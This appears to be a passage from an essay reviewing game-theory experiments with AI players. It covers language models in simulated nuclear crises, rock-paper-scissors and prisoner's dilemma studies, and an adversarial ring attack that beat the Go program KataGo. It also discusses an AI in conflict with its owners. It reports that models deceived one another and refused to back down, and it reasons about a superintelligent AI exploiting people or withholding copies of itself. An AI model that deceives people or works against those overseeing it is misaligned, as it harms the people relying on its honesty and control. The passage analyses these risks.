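In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. He reported that the models tried to deceive one another and that threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence. This resembles a game of Chicken in which neither driver will swerve, but the models had no cities to lose and may have been imitating the way leaders act in crises described in books.

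Earlier models were easier to beat. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play a version of rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. On average, people facing that program won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. The models did better than people against the other program, so they did adapt to some extent. DeepSeek-R1, which was built to reason at length, did worst against the program that people beat.

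In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) found that language models did at least as well as the best of 240 standard strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also compared how quickly people and models adapted when an opponent changed strategy, but they tested only ten people, and the paper contradicts itself about whether people or models adapted faster.

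### What people expect from a machine

How people play against an AI depends partly on what they think it will do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students each played the guessing game in groups of three, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

The students picked an average of 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to work out the equilibrium, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

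Both models chose 50. The students had expected far more reasoning from them, but this mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 would have won. The evidence that people choose lower numbers against AI is fairly weak. Students always played against people first, so they may have understood the game better by the time they faced the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the one session in which the relevant game came first, the difference in averages was no longer statistically significant.

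The experiment took place in April 2024 with models that are now very old, but the risk it illustrates doesn't depend on how good the models are. People who expect an AI to be perfectly rational or naturally cooperative give it an opportunity to exploit them if it is neither.

### Beating a superhuman player

A much weaker player can also exploit a more capable player's weaknesses. Programs have played the board game Go better than any person since the late 2010s, and KataGo is one of the strongest. In research published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly and lost to human amateurs.

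It won mainly by letting KataGo's stones form a large ring and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same trick worked against other strong programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

Several of the same researchers tested defences in 2024. They trained KataGo on positions that contained the trick, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and tried a program with a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

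Go is a zero-sum game in which both players can see every stone, so no opponent could exploit a perfect player. The result shows that a player can be far better than people in nearly every position and still fall well short of the outcome that perfect play would guarantee. This is some reason to doubt that a superintelligent AI would be free of blind spots.

But the attackers had advantages that people in a real conflict might not have. They could practise against a copy of KataGo that couldn't change in response, and losing did them no harm while they learned. An AI in conflict with people could withhold copies of itself and might correct its weakness after one defeat. Its developers could search for weaknesses beforehand, while they still controlled it.

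### From the laboratory to superintelligence

No experiment with current systems can test how a superintelligent AI would play. The theory's guarantees, such as those for a player who flips a fair coin in Matching Pennies or for a Bayesian receiver, don't need such a test. But experiments can show whether real players meet the conditions for those guarantees.

Games between language models are weak evidence about the goals Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on. Experimenters tell the models what each outcome is worth and which moves they may make. A model that cooperates for points in a prisoner's dilemma may not treat a conflict with its owner as a prisoner's dilemma, and it may have moves that nobody listed. The next version of the model may also behave quite differently.

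Findings about people should carry over better than findings about AI systems, because people will change much less. If people can't tell true claims from false ones in a fast conversation with today's models, they have no reason to expect to do better against a more capable one. The Bayesian guarantee would then not cover them, whatever kind of AI they were talking to.
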